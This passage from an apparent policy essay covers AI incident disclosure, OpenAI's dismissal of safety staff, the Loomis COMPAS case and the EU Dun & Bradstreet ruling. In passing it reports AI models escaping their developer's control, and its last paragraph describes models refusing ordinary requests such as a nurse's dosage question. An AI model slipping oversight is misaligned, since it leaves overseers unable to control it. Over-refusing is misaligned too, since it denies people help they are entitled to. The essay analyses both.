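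Some of the consequences fell on employees. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them confirmed that they had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research during their inquiry. OpenAI said that the employees had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies, which may be right. But the attorneys general had told the company in August not to punish protected whistleblowing, and evaluators aren't on SB 53's list of people whom an employee may safely tell. Other employees may well have concluded that it is safer to say nothing.

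Disclosure most clearly benefited other victims. Duball reports that by 30 September OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations about its models' misbehaviour. An organisation that receives one can change its passwords and look for damage without waiting for a court. This is probably the episode's best example of disclosure working by itself, because the recipients had both a reason to use the information and the power to do so.

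### A secret risk score in Wisconsin

A person harmed by an automated decision usually can't issue a subpoena, so a remedy depends on what the law entitles that person to know. In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It rated Loomis high risk on all three scales. The judge referred to the scores in sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

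Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated its scoring method as a trade secret. Loomis could see his scores and the answers that went into them, but he couldn't find out how much each answer counted. He argued that this violated his right to due process.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could check the accuracy of the information about him, and that the score had not determined the sentence, which the trial judge said would have been the same without it. But the court barred judges from relying on COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required any report that includes a score to carry written warnings, including that the method is secret and that some studies have questioned whether it treats minority offenders fairly.

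Being able to check the inputs is useful, since a wrong date of birth or someone else's conviction could ruin a score. But Loomis's complaint was about the weights. If the program had counted a parent's criminal record as heavily as his own, accurate answers would have produced an unfair result, and he could not have shown it. The warnings don't solve this either, because a judge who reads them learns to be careful but not how far to discount the score. The students in the coin experiment lacked the same guidance and so discounted too little.

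Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case. The lawyers on both sides could answer few of the court's questions about it, and the majority had refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017.

### The right to an explanation in the European Union

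The EU's Court of Justice took a very different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. She asked for an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

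The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually used on her data to reach the result. The company need not describe every step of the calculation, but handing over an algorithm or a complex formula isn't enough, because she couldn't understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. Suppose she learned that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of six months. She could then check the address records and correct them if they were wrong, or argue that moving house is weak evidence of whether she pays her phone bill.

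A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to know. An Austrian law couldn't decide the matter in advance by generally refusing access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. In Wisconsin, by contrast, Northpointe's claim of secrecy prevailed without the court examining the method. Cofone and Strandburg argue that officials shouldn't accept such claims at face value, because a company may claim secrecy to protect a real innovation or to hide a poor design, and outsiders can't tell which.

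The two courts were answering different legal questions. The Wisconsin court was applying a constitutional guarantee to a sentence that a human judge had imposed, while the European court was interpreting a detailed regulation on automated decisions. That regulation doesn't generally cover the work of police and criminal courts, for which the EU has separate rules. Even so, a customer refused a cheap phone contract in Vienna has a clearer right to an explanation than a man facing six years in a Wisconsin prison, and that result is hard to defend on its merits.

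Neither ruling gave the person what they had wanted. Loomis kept his sentence, and the Austrian customer still had to return to a court in Vienna to establish what Dun & Bradstreet owed her. But an explanation can lead to a remedy in the EU because the regulation also lets people contest a purely automated decision, ask for a human to review it and claim compensation for damage. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court had held that producing a score can count as such a decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. A rejected applicant such as Erin Kistler could therefore have a promising claim in Europe if recruiters rarely looked past the score. In her American suit, she must first persuade a judge that a 1970 law covers the software.

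### Where disclosure has changed conduct

The face-analysis audit is the strongest of these cases, and it succeeded under favourable conditions. Outsiders produced the figures, so the companies couldn't choose flattering ones. The figures were easy to compare, they embarrassed companies that cared about their customers' opinion, and the companies could fix the fault within months. Researchers then tested the products again. The Los Angeles cards had most of these advantages too and evidently influenced diners, but it is now doubtful whether they prevented illness.

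Disclosure has needed someone with legal power to follow it up when ordinary people can't respond effectively. Customers cancelling their subscriptions could hardly have made OpenAI reveal its 80 losses of control, but the attorney general could demand an answer. If the Austrian customer gets a proper explanation, it will be because a court can order one. SB 53 only partly meets this condition, because the office that receives developers' reports has no express power to question the developers who file them.

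Legislators most easily overlook the condition that the company's cheapest response must be the one they want. It was cheaper to add sesame than to clean the bakery. An AI law could cause the same problem if it made developers publish how often their models refuse dangerous requests. The easiest way to improve that figure is to make a model refuse anything that sounds dangerous, including a nurse's question about how much of a drug is fatal. Developers would have less reason to do this if they also had to publish the rate of mistaken refusals and an outsider measured both figures.
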